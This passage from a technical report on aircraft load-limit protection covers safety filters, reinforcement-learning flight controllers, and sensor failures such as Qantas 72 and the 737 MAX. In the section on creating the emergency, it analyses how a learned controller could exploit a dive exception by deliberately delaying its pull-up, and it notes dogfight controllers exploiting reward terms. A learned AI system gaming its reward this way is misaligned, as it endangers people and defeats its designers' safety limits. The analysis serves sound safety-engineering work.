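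Autenrieb tested his filter on a simulated missile, comparing it with software that clips the requested angle of attack. The requested angle was 15 degrees and the limit was 10. With a fast controller, the clipped system overshot the limit. A slow controller avoided the overshoot but made the missile sluggish even far from any limit. With the filter, the missile stayed within the limit even with the fast controller, because the filter accounted for how the missile was already moving. In a longer simulation, the filter also kept the missile within its changing limits as it accelerated from 100 to 1,500 m/s.

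The filter lost this advantage when Autenrieb added disturbances or changed the missile's aerodynamics by up to 40% without updating the filter's model. It then broke the limit, as the clipped versions did. He added a recovery term that acts when h is negative and stops the violation from growing. With this term, the filter briefly left the safe set and then returned.

The recovery term would not keep the diving aircraft from hitting the ground. Applied to the ground, it would require dh/dt to be at least zero, and a 2.5 g pull meets that condition by keeping the shortfall at 49 m. Reducing the shortfall takes more than 2.5 g. An aircraft can also recover after briefly exceeding an angle-of-attack limit, but not after hitting the ground.

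Autenrieb's limit depends on speed but not height, so it would not permit the exception that the dive needs. A designer could add height as an input, but Autenrieb's calculation assumes that the limits change slowly, and the dive rule changes them suddenly. Raising the limit from 2.5 to 3.5 g is harmless because it enlarges the safe set. Lowering it again would put an aircraft pulling 3 g outside the set, so the software should wait until the load has fallen below 2.5 g before it restores the normal limit.

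### What relaxing a constraint does to the guarantee

Many designers add slack variables, as in model predictive control, for cases where no command satisfies every condition. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that the resulting command may not be safe. If the slack is on the ground-avoidance condition, the filter can return a command that lets a diving aircraft hit the ground.

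*Safe Receding-Horizon Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Using Constrained Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2026) uses a form of slack that keeps the guarantee. It multiplies the slack variable κ by the margin, so that in simplified form the condition becomes

dh/dt + α(h) + κh ≥ 0.

Inside the safe set, the filter can make κ as large as it needs. At the edge, where the margin h is zero, the slack term disappears and the margin still must not shrink. The slack therefore affects how early the filter intervenes but does not let the aircraft leave the set. However, the proof that a solution always exists assumes the control can take any value, so there might be no solution with a 2.5 g clamp.

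Some conflicts between safety conditions hardly need a remedy. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), two conditions can conflict only when a drone's thrust lines up exactly with the direction of an obstacle. The filter then has to relax one of them, but the drone can leave that alignment at once. By contrast, the conflict in the dive covers a range of heights and angles, and no momentary command gets the aircraft out of it.

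For the dive, the designer should put the slack on the load limit, cap the slack at 1 g, and calculate the ground condition for N = 3.5. The filter then no longer guarantees that the load stays below 2.5 g, but as long as the model is accurate, it guarantees that the aircraft stays above the ground from any state where h, calculated for 3.5 g, is at least zero. The guard is still necessary. Without it, the filter would delay its correction on every descent until recovery required 3.5 g.

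Even then, choosing the closest safe command at each moment does not produce the gentlest recovery, because changing the command as little as possible early on makes a harder pull necessary later. From 300 m, with k = 1 and a controller that keeps diving, the filter would command only 1.2 g at first. It would pass 3 g after about two seconds and peak near 3.4 g, although a steady 2.76 g from the start would have been enough. The aircraft would also clear the ground by less than a metre.

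A better choice is to set N to the load the recovery needs plus the 0.25 g allowance suggested for the dive rule, or about 3 g from 300 m. The filter would then start at about 2.2 g and never command more than 3 g, because the barrier condition cannot require more than N while h is positive. Alternatively, the software could stop filtering once the exception applies and fly the backup pull-up, since there is little reason to preserve the commands of a controller that is flying the aircraft into the ground.

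An aircraft that starts the dive at 200 m is outside even the 3.5 g set. The study of quadrotor filtering under acceleration limits gives its filter a fallback command for such states, but the safety guarantee does not cover them. It recommends activating constraints earlier, flying more slowly or allowing more acceleration. At 200 m it is too late for the first two, and the third would exceed the 3.5 g cap. Hobbs and colleagues note that heading back towards the safe set is not always the best response when a collision is inevitable, and cite a method that minimises the damage instead.

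## Learned flight controllers: rewards, constraints and exceptions they can exploit

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to fly an aircraft by trial and error over thousands of simulated flights, called episodes. At each step it receives a reward, a number that measures how well the flight is going, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. Because the designers write the reward and the program learns how to fly, they have to impose any safety limit through the reward, a separate constraint, or a filter around the finished controller.

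### Putting a load limit into training

The simplest method subtracts points for breaking the limit. Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, trained a neural network that corrects the pilot's pitch commands in a simulated F-16. The network earns 0.1 points for every step it stays in the air. It loses points for following the pilot's command poorly and for exceeding limits on angle of attack, load factor and pitch rate. For a load factor n above the limit, the loss is proportional to

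((n − limit)/limit)².

The episode ends early with a 400-point penalty if at least two of the three quantities stay beyond their limits for two seconds, and with a 600-point penalty if any one of them exceeds its limit by 50%.

With a limit of 2.5 g, the 600-point loss would begin at 3.75 g, which is ultimate load. The penalty below that is mild: if the load term has a weight of 1, a 3 g pull loses 0.04 points per step, less than the 0.1 points earned for staying in the air. Exceeding 2.5 g or even 3.75 g would not by itself end the episode, because load is only one of the three quantities. This leniency would allow the rescue in the dive example, but it would also allow a 3 g pull at 3,000 m.

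In simulation, the network kept the aircraft within its limits during a rolling manoeuvre in which a conventional protection system failed. In another test, the most negative pitch command briefly took the aircraft past a limit. Catak and colleagues accepted this because they had defined failure as exceeding a limit for at least two seconds.

A constrained Markov decision process separates the limit from the reward. Each step has a reward and a cost, and the algorithm looks for a controller that will

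maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d.

During training, the algorithm typically subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. It raises the weight when the average cost is above the limit d and lowers it when the average is below, so the designer chooses d and the algorithm determines how large the penalty has to be.

Bounding the expected cost is a problem because it limits only the average over all episodes. Let the cost be the load in excess of 2.5 g, multiplied by time, and let the bound d be 0.01 g-seconds per flight. Each row of the table describes 1,000 flights whose average cost is exactly d.

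| Exceedance in 1,000 flights | Worst flight | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 g for 0.1 s in every flight | 0.01 g-seconds | 0.01 g-seconds |
| 3 g for 5 s in four flights | 2.5 g-seconds | 0.01 g-seconds |
| 5 g for 4 s in one flight | 10 g-seconds | 0.01 g-seconds |

The load in the last row is far beyond ultimate load and could break the wings, yet it satisfies the constraint just as the first row does. A tighter bound makes such flights rarer but does not limit how severe they can be. Suppose one flight in 10,000 needs a 3 g recovery lasting 5.2 seconds. The average exceedance is 0.00026 g-seconds per flight, and a bound set at that level would still permit four seconds at 5 g once in about 38,000 flights.

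A designer could instead score each flight 1 if it exceeds 3.5 g and 0 otherwise, so that the expected score is the probability of exceeding the cap. That probability is more useful to bound but hard to measure. An event that happens once in 1,000 flights has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 training flights.

A safety filter enforces its limit in every flight, not just on average. However, if the filter is active during training, training never includes the result of diving too low, so the controller may learn to keep diving and rely on the filter to pull up.

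### Learned controllers in fighters

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The program had perfect information about both aircraft, an advantage no real fighter has, according to Aviation Today (2020).

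*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's runner-up, which also beat the pilot 5–0. It had three specialised controllers and a selector that chose between them ten times a second. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost the fight, so the reward included a penalty for low flying, which began at around 1,400 feet and reached nearly 4 points per step by 1,200 feet. But the selector could earn up to 5 points per step for a well-aimed shot, so a shot from 1,100 feet still brought a net gain of about 1 point.

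The specialised controllers also gave less weight to later rewards and penalties. They acted 50 times a second, and the weight fell by 1% with each step. A penalty six seconds away therefore had only 5% of the weight of an immediate one. A 2.5 g pull-up in the dive example takes slightly longer than that.

Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions in 3,900 fights, and the aircraft lost 30 of them by breaching the floor. The version entered in the final lost none of its 300 test fights this way, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

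Two of the specialised controllers earned reward for pointing at the opponent, whichever way it was facing, so they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The program used head-on shots against the human pilot, although two aircraft flying straight at each other have very little time to avoid a collision. Potomac Officers Club reports that Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the event, said Heron's program took shots that would not be attempted in training. The contest's scoring rewarded damage to the opponent, and a reward based on that score does not discourage such shots unless a designer adds a penalty for them.

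DARPA then moved the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, which learned controllers first flew in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The simulations had no rule against overloading the structure, and the team added one before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. If a simulator doesn't model structural failure, a controller can win thousands of fights with manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft.

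Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The first dogfights against a crewed F-16, in September 2023, began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision.

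According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, DARPA says the AI broke none of the training rules, which set out airmen's safety and ethical norms. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the safety pilots never had to take over in the flights leading up to the dogfights. This is good evidence that the system as a whole was safe in those tests, but weaker evidence about the learned controllers, since they could have learned the rules or the surrounding software could have kept them from breaking any.

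Developers have since flown learned controllers on more aircraft but have published little about limits. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown in an F-16 from the ordinary fleet. A kit lets the pilot switch between human and AI control and leaves the jet's core software unchanged, so the F-16's load limiter probably still applies to the agent's commands. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real target in eight X-62 flights. Saab has flown its own agents on the Gripen E, and Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* says only that safety and control were part of their development from the start. None of the three announcements gives a load limit or describes how the agent behaves near one. The 2024 Guardrails flights are more useful to a designer because the team published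 the limits and the overshoots, although a human pilot gave the commands.

### Recovering upside down

Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller that the pilot can activate to return a jet trainer to level flight. They work at Turkish Aerospace, which makes the aircraft, and tested the controller only in simulation. Its reward depends mainly on how level the flight path is, and less on how level the wings are. Early versions moved the stick back and forth, so the team added a penalty for rapid stick movements.

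The early controllers often pushed the nose down from a climb, causing negative load, which pushes the pilot up out of the seat. The team therefore ended the episode whenever the load fell below −2 g. The controller then learned to roll the aircraft over in a steep climb, pull the nose down towards the horizon and roll upright. Pulling the nose down while rolled over keeps the load positive. From a 45-degree climb with the aircraft banked 100 degrees, this controller levelled the flight path in about eight seconds, while the conventional controller never fully levelled it.

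The company's experts preferred the learned recoveries, and rolling inverted is a sensible way to avoid negative load. But the reward has no matching limit on positive load. In a dive, training would tend to favour the hardest pull the wing can produce, because it levels the path soonest. In the dive example, that pull is 4 g, which is above ultimate load. Both comparisons in Demir and colleagues' paper start from a climb, so they don't show how hard the controller pulls out of a dive.

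Ending the episode when a controller breaks the limit deters it only if continuing would have earned it more points. Here it would, because each step can earn up to 1 point. If the controller instead lost a point for every second before it was level, ending the episode early would reduce its losses, and training would encourage it to break the limit as soon as possible.

### Learning the limit from pilots

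Designers who struggle to write a good reward can try to learn one from pilots. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) explains that this is attractive because experts recognise good handling but cannot directly express why it is good. Experts can choose the better of two flights more easily than they can write a formula.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, used such choices to train a controller for a simulated fast jet. Their method assumes that an evaluator prefers flight j to flight i with probability

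1/(1 + exp((Gᵢ − Gⱼ)/β)),

where G is a flight's total reward and β reflects how often the evaluator makes mistakes. The method first finds scores for whole flights that fit the evaluator's choices. It then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about quantities such as height and distance. Each end point of the tree, or leaf, has a reward equal to the average score of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time they spent there. The controller trains on these rewards and produces new flights for the evaluator to compare.

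These experiments used a formula instead of a pilot as the evaluator, so the team could check what the tree had learned. In one task, the jet had to chase another without dropping below a height of 50 in the simulator's units. The tree found this threshold from only 30 time steps, spread over four of 200 flights. The trained controller still went below it in 8 of 500 flights, so a reward learned this way can reproduce a limit but doesn't enforce it.

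An exception to a limit is much harder to learn. Suppose 50 flights exceed 2.5 g. In 49, the aircraft makes a needlessly hard turn at altitude, which the evaluator dislikes, and in one it recovers from a low dive. If the bad flights score −1, the good one scores +1 and all spend the same time above the limit, the leaf for loads above 2.5 g gets a reward of −0.96. The tree has learned the ordinary limit but would also penalise the recovery.

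Another question, about height, could separate the rescue from the turns. But Bewley and colleagues simplify their trees to keep them readable, and with their settings an extra leaf is kept only if it corrects more than about 0.5% of the comparisons. A single rescue might not affect that many. If one flight in 10,000 involves such an emergency, a sample of 200 flights has only a 2% chance of containing one. The height needed also depends on speed and dive angle, but each question in the tree concerns only one quantity. A designer could help by giving the tree the difference between the height available and the height needed as a single quantity.

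Inverse constrained learning infers constraints from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. It assumes that the experts' goal is known, such as arriving quickly, and trains a controller to achieve it without constraints. If that controller often pulls 3 g and the experts never do, the method adds a constraint that forbids 3 g. It then retrains the controller and repeats the process until the controller behaves like the experts.

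This method would learn "never exceed 2.5 g" from thousands of ordinary airline descents, with no exception for emergencies. Even recordings of emergencies would not show the exception if they came from an Airbus in normal law, because the software would have limited every pilot to 2.5 g. Adding one recording of another aircraft pulling 3 g in an emergency would not help if the learned constraint depends only on load, because the method would have to treat the manoeuvre as a mistake or permit 3 g everywhere.

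Designers can make up for the shortage by starting more simulated flights in dangerous conditions. Pope and colleagues biased a quarter of their starting positions towards low altitude, and Demir and colleagues started episodes across the whole range of upsets. A controller can still perform poorly in conditions its training left out. Catak and colleagues trained their network without roll commands, and the load oscillated when they tested it in rolling manoeuvres. They attribute the oscillation to the small weight the network had learned to give its roll inputs.

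Adding emergencies to training also distorts a bound on average exceedance. If half the training flights need 2.6 g-seconds of exceedance to recover, the bound has to be at least 1.3 g-seconds per flight, or the controller must let some aircraft crash. In ordinary service, where almost no flight is an emergency, the same bound would permit 1.3 g-seconds of unnecessary exceedance on every flight. A limit that depends on the aircraft's state avoids this problem because it doesn't change with the mix of flights.

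### Creating the emergency

The dive rule has such a limit, which allows 3.5 g once the aircraft no longer has enough height to recover at 2.5 g. Suppose a learned controller has to descend from 1,000 m to level flight just above the ground, and loses 1 point per second. The aircraft starts in the 30-degree dive and, as before, its speed stays at 200 m/s and the load builds instantly.

| Height at which the pull begins | Load factor | Total time |
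|---|---|---|
| 349 m | 2.5 g | 13.4 s |
| 264 m | 3.0 g | 12.6 s |
| 213 m | 3.5 g | 12.1 s |

The controller gets the highest reward by diving past 349 m, which makes the guard true, and pulling 3.5 g at the last possible moment. This saves 1.4 seconds without breaking any part of the rule. The aircraft stays above the ground and under the cap. The higher limit applies because the aircraft is too low to recover at 2.5 g, but only the controller's own delay caused that emergency.

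Trial and error could easily lead to this, without any plan by the controller to abuse the exception. Training varies the controller's actions at random, so it will sometimes pull up a tenth of a second late, at 339 m. Under a fixed 2.5 g limit the aircraft would crash, and the controller would learn to pull up earlier. Under the dive rule it can pull slightly harder, survive, and level out about a tenth of a second sooner. Training then reinforces the delay, and for the same reason it reinforces longer delays, down to 213 m.

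A pull that begins at 213 m leaves no room for a gust or a late response. A large crash penalty discourages waiting this long only if crashes occur in training. With a 100-point penalty, waiting still increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a crash by less than about 1.4 percentage points. In a simulator with no gusts or sensor errors, it might not raise the chance at all. Limiting the load to what the recovery requires, plus a small margin, doesn't help, because waiting increases the load required.

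These figures come from the pull-up formula, not from an experiment with a trained controller. The head-on attacks and the inverted recoveries do show that learned controllers fly manoeuvres nobody specified when the exact terms of their rewards favour them.

### Keeping the exception for real emergencies

The most direct remedy is to forbid the delay. In normal operation, the aircraft should always be able to recover at 2.5 g, with some height to spare:

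> In normal mode, the controller shall always satisfy height needed + 50 m ≤ height available.

In the steady dive, the controller would break this requirement at 399 m, before the guard becomes true at 349 m. Without the 50 m margin, a controller could fly along the edge of the guarded region and let ordinary turbulence push it across. If the requirement is only another penalty in the reward, the controller may still break it when doing so increases the total reward. A filter calculated for 2.5 g can enforce the requirement whatever the controller has learned, except in large gusts.

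Another remedy is to subtract points when the controller enters the guarded region. In the descent above, any penalty over 1.4 points removes the gain from waiting. Penalising entry is better than penalising load above 2.5 g, which can make a crash score higher than a rescue. If wake turbulence throws the aircraft into the region, the controller loses the same points for entry whatever it does next, so the penalty doesn't discourage it from pulling hard enough to recover.

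The weakness of this method, as of any weighted sum of penalties, is that it depends on the size of the penalty. Ten points would be enough here, but not if somebody later added a 20-point bonus for arriving before another aircraft. The selector in Lockheed Martin's dogfighting program had the same weakness, because it gained 5 points for a shot and lost 4 for flying low.

Designers should also compute the guard outside the learned controller, from measurements the controller cannot alter, so that it cannot declare its own emergencies. But an independent guard doesn't prevent the delay, since it would correctly detect that the aircraft is too low.

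The independent software could also fly the recovery itself, so that the learned controller never commands more than 2.5 g. But if the episode ends when the software takes over at 349 m, the controller loses only 6.5 points, compared with 13.4 for a proper descent. It will then learn to dive straight into the guarded region unless the penalty for entering it exceeds 6.9 points. If the episode instead continues until the aircraft is level, and the software pulls 2.75 g, the gain from diving falls to about 1 point.

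A filter for 2.5 g recoverability is the strongest of these protections because it doesn't depend on getting the reward right. The entry penalty is still useful during training because it teaches the controller to pull up in time without relying on the filter. Designers can test this by flying the trained controller in a simulator with the filter, gusts, faults and sensor errors switched off. If the controller starts from a safe height, it should never make the guard true, and if it does, its own flying is the cause.

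## Recognising the situation that justifies an exception

If other software computes the guard, a learned controller can't trigger the exception itself, but the guard still depends on measurements of height, speed and dive angle. In the dive example, a wrong measurement can make the software miss a real emergency and hold the aircraft to 2.5 g, so that it hits the ground. It can also make the software detect an emergency that doesn't exist and order an unnecessary violent manoeuvre.

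Adding a buffer to the height needed for recovery makes missed emergencies rarer and false alarms more common. The table gives the chance of each from a single altimeter reading during the 30-degree dive, where recovery at 2.5 g takes 349 m. It assumes that the altimeter's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 m and that every other measurement is exact.

| Buffer | Missed emergency at 300 m | False emergency at 400 m |
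|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 25 m | 0.15% | 15% |
| 50 m | 0.004% | 48% |

The false emergencies at 400 m matter little, because half a second later the aircraft really will need more than 2.5 g. At 3,000 m, errors of this size would practically never trigger the exception. Random noise is therefore fairly easy to handle, but equipment can also fail outright. A faulty unit on a Qantas flight in 2008 gave an angle of attack nearly 50 degrees too high, and a sensor on a Lion Air flight in 2018 read about 20 degrees too high.

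### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. It had three units that measured angle of attack, airspeed and other quantities. One unit began to send brief, wildly wrong values, probably because its processor was labelling the value of one quantity as another. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's accident investigator, traces how these values affected the control surfaces on the tail.

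The flight control computers compared the three angles of attack 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the median for more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. For shorter errors they had another defence. They normally steered by the average of the first two units, and if either jumped, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted one new average without checking it. The first pitch-down happened in five steps:

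1. The faulty unit sent an angle of attack of about 50 degrees, when the true angle was about 2 degrees. The computers held the last good value.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computers kept using the unit.
3. Another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers averaged it with the correct value from the second unit and got 26 degrees.
4. An angle that high would mean a stall. Stall protection ordered 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed ordered another 6.
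5. The elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, moved by 10 degrees. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and for nearly two seconds the captain's pull on the stick had no effect.

Airbus ran a simulation with these values and reproduced the recorded elevator movement. The load factor fell to −0.8 g, which threw unbelted people against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

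Averaging also hid the error. The software turns off stall protection when the angle it is using exceeds 30 degrees, because such a value is probably wrong. The false reading alone would have exceeded that threshold, but its average with a correct reading did not.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS to make the controls feel heavier near a stall and reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

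Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor on the left side. Investigators found that it had not been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Indonesian investigator KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) shows that the left sensor, which MCAS was using, disagreed with the right by about 21 degrees from the takeoff run onwards.

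When the flaps came up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 degrees on its scale. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, and later retracted them. Over the next five minutes MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and the pilots brought it back up with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. Each use of the switches reset MCAS, but it acted again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later. Pulling back on the column normally stops nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the system so that this safeguard did not work while MCAS was active.

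The captain then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed nose-up for three seconds. The next automatic movement lasted eight seconds and took the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4 degrees. The aircraft crashed into the sea soon afterwards, killing all 189 people aboard.

Comparing the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors would have exposed the fault, but MCAS did not compare them. The display software was supposed to warn the crew if the sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. By mistake, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. About 20% of airlines had bought the gauge, but Lion Air was not one of them.

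SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, Ethiopian investigators concluded that a broken sensor again made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. They blamed electrical faults for the sensor's failure. The NTSB instead says an object, most likely a bird, knocked off the sensor's vane. On either account, false data from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

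### How sure the software needs to be

These functions responded with full force to a danger that did not exist. But software that waited for certainty would miss real emergencies, so a designer has to choose how likely an emergency must be before the limit rises.

Let p be the probability, given the sensor readings, that the aircraft will hit the ground if it stays within the 2.5 g limit. Let C be the loss from the impact and c the loss from exceeding the limit, and suppose that a harder pull would always save the aircraft.

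| Choice | Cost if the emergency is real | Cost if it is false | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 2.5 g limit | C | 0 | pC |
| Exceed it | c | c | c |

The exceedance is worth permitting when

pC > c, or equivalently p > c/C.

If the harder pull saves the aircraft only a fraction s of the time, the condition becomes psC > c.

Suppose an exceedance costs $1 million in inspection and repairs, and a crash costs $1 billion. The software should then permit the pull whenever the chance of a crash is above 0.1%. With the altimeter described above, and no other information about height, the chance reaches 0.1% at a measured height of about 426 m, which gives a buffer of 77 m. In practice, the software can start a 2.5 g pull at 426 m and raise the limit only if later readings show that 2.5 g is not enough.

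### Why most activations would be false

The probability p also depends on how rare real emergencies are. Suppose one occurs every million flight hours, and the software falsely detects one every 10,000 hours. If it never misses a real emergency, over a million hours it will detect one real emergency and 100 false ones, so about 99% of its activations will be false.

| Average time between false detections | False detections per million hours | Share of activations that are false |
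|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 100 | 99% |
| 100,000 hours | 10 | 91% |
| 1 million hours | 1 | 50% |
| 28 million hours | 0.04 | 3% |

The last row uses the record of the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. According to the ATSB, Qantas flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this design flaw caused a pitch-down. A single event gives only a rough rate, but that rate indicates how reliable detection must be for most activations to be real.

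Even the first row is demanding. Software that checks the guard 25 times a second makes 90,000 checks an hour, so one false detection in 10,000 hours is one false detection in 900 million checks. A guard that was correct on 99.9% of checks would be wrong 90 times an hour.

A detector can be worth having even if about 99% of its activations are false alarms. Each activation then has about a 1% chance of being a real emergency, which is ten times the 0.1% threshold above which an inspection is worthwhile. The operator would spend $101 million on 101 inspections to prevent a crash that costs $1 billion.

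That calculation assumes that a false activation leads only to an inspection. If false activations can also cause crashes, the exception does more harm than good when more than one in 100 of them does so, because it prevents only one crash over the million hours. The two MAX crashes came from false activations, so c should include this risk, although accidents that investigators studied because they were fatal cannot show how often false activations kill.

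A designer can tolerate more false detections in software that only raises the g limit than in software that flies the recovery. If a false detection at 3,000 m only raises the limit to 3.5 g, the aircraft's flight does not change unless the controller also commands more than 2.5 g. If the same detection starts an automatic pull-up, every false detection causes a manoeuvre.

### What the safeguards cost

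The usual defence against a bad sensor is to have several and compare them. With three sensors, the software can use the median, which one wrong value can't move far. On Qantas flight 72, the median would have stayed near 2 degrees. Airbus didn't use the median because the first sensor was on the left of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. In a sideslip, the two on the right could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too.

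Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree, so the pilots must fly without it.

Extra detectors help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two detectors must agree before the limit rises, and each gives a false detection lasting about a second once in 10,000 hours. Their false detections would almost never overlap by chance. But if one in 100 comes from a problem that affects both detectors, such as an outdated terrain map, they will agree falsely once in a million hours. If real emergencies are equally rare, about half of all activations will be false. Requiring agreement also increases the number of missed emergencies. If each detector independently misses 1% of them, the pair misses about 2%.

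Persistence checks, which make a signal last for a set time before it counts, filter out brief errors, but the aircraft loses height while they run. In the dive, a 0.2-second check uses 20 m of height and raises the load needed from 2.76 g to 2.88 g. The one-second check on the A330 would take longer than the 0.9 seconds available to start a 3.5 g recovery. Airbus varied its checks by phase of flight. Below 500 feet, stall protection waits until the angle of attack has been too high for two seconds, so spikes like those on Qantas flight 72 could not activate it near the ground. No persistence check would have caught the fault on Lion Air flight 610, because the sensor was wrong throughout the flight.

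A designer can also limit what each activation can do. MCAS limited how far each activation moved the stabiliser, but not the number of activations. Three movements as large as the first, with no correction from the pilots, would have taken the stabiliser to the end of its nose-down travel. The exceedance budget for the dive should therefore cover repeated pulls as well as single ones. However, a rule allowing only one activation per flight would leave the aircraft unprotected in a second emergency.

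Repeated activation is evidence of a false alarm, because pushing the nose down should have reduced the angle of attack if it had really been too high. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the pilots noticed that something was wrong. They switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser, and when they switched it on again, the nose went down. They then switched it off for the rest of the flight to Jakarta and trimmed by hand. An aircraft with nobody aboard needs software that can make the same test and stop a function that isn't working.

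The remaining safeguard is to switch the exception off when the data look unreliable. Auto GCAS does this under its requirement to do no harm, and Airbus's degraded control laws do the same with some protections. On Qantas flight 72, the crew received both stall and overspeed warnings, which are hard to reconcile because a stall warning normally means the aircraft is too slow and an overspeed warning means it is too fast. Software could treat such a contradiction as a reason to distrust the data.

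However, the fault that makes the data doubtful may also have caused the dive. A false airspeed could make an autopilot push the nose down, and the disagreement between airspeed sensors would then disable the exception just when the aircraft needed it. Doubt is also not always a reason to keep the normal limit. If two altimeters read 300 m and 600 m and the software has no reason to prefer either, the chance of a crash at 2.5 g is about one half, so the decision rule strongly favours allowing the harder pull. Disabling the exception is the better choice when a false activation would be about as dangerous as the emergency.

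### Monitors that estimate risk in flight

The decision rule needs a probability, but most monitors report only whether a constraint is violated. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating how machine-learning components perform in different situations, criticises existing methods for this limitation. It adds that the situation itself, such as rain or night, may be uncertain, and that the estimate should reflect that uncertainty.

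*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that comes closer to what the rule needs. It warns test pilots to abandon a manoeuvre in an aircraft whose behaviour is not fully known. In the simulations, the pilot pushed the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each, and the flight counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The monitor had to give a warning a quarter of a second before that.

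The monitor uses the last three measurements to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then checks whether the prediction looks more like earlier safe flights or unsafe ones. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the warning threshold so that the monitor misses no more than a chosen fraction of unsafe flights.

In tests on 500 simulated flights, the miss rate stayed within the chosen bound. The monitor also left more safe flights free of warnings than every alternative except a simple threshold on the predicted sideways acceleration, which uses the known 0.5 g limit directly. This suggests that, for the dive, the formula for the height needed may work better than a comparison with past flights.

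The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft resembles the simulated ones, and it limits missed emergencies but not false alarms. Its strength also depends on the number of unsafe examples. Feldman and colleagues used 50, so the lowest miss rate their formula can guarantee is about 2%, unless the monitor warns all the time. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 1,000 would take 999 examples, which could come from simulation but not from records of real emergencies.

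Other monitors check whether a system is working in conditions it can handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds and tests them on software that finds the runway during landing. One checks that the operating conditions are those the designers expected, another looks for inputs unlike the training data, and the third looks for odd behaviour inside the model or in its output. If a learned component estimated the height of the ground, all three could help detect a bad estimate, though an unusual input doesn't prove the estimate is wrong.

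A simpler monitor can prevent a dangerous situation instead of detecting it. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes software on NASA drones that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The team proved that the monitor's code matched its specification. Such a proof would not have helped on Lion Air flight 610, because the software there received a false measurement.

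Damage to the aircraft makes the decision harder, because a weakened wing might fail at 3.5 g. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) reports flight tests of a method that estimates propeller damage from accelerometer readings. The method was accurate in most cases, even for damage of only 2 mm, but it estimated slight damage when there was none.

For the dive rule, software would also have to convert such an estimate into a safe load factor. The envelope estimator that airline crews tried in the Delft simulator did this for lift but not for structural strength. If the software missed real damage, it could allow a pull that breaks the wing, but if it falsely detected damage and lowered the cap to 2.6 g, an undamaged aircraft diving from 300 m would hit the ground.

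## Testing and certifying limits that depend on the situation

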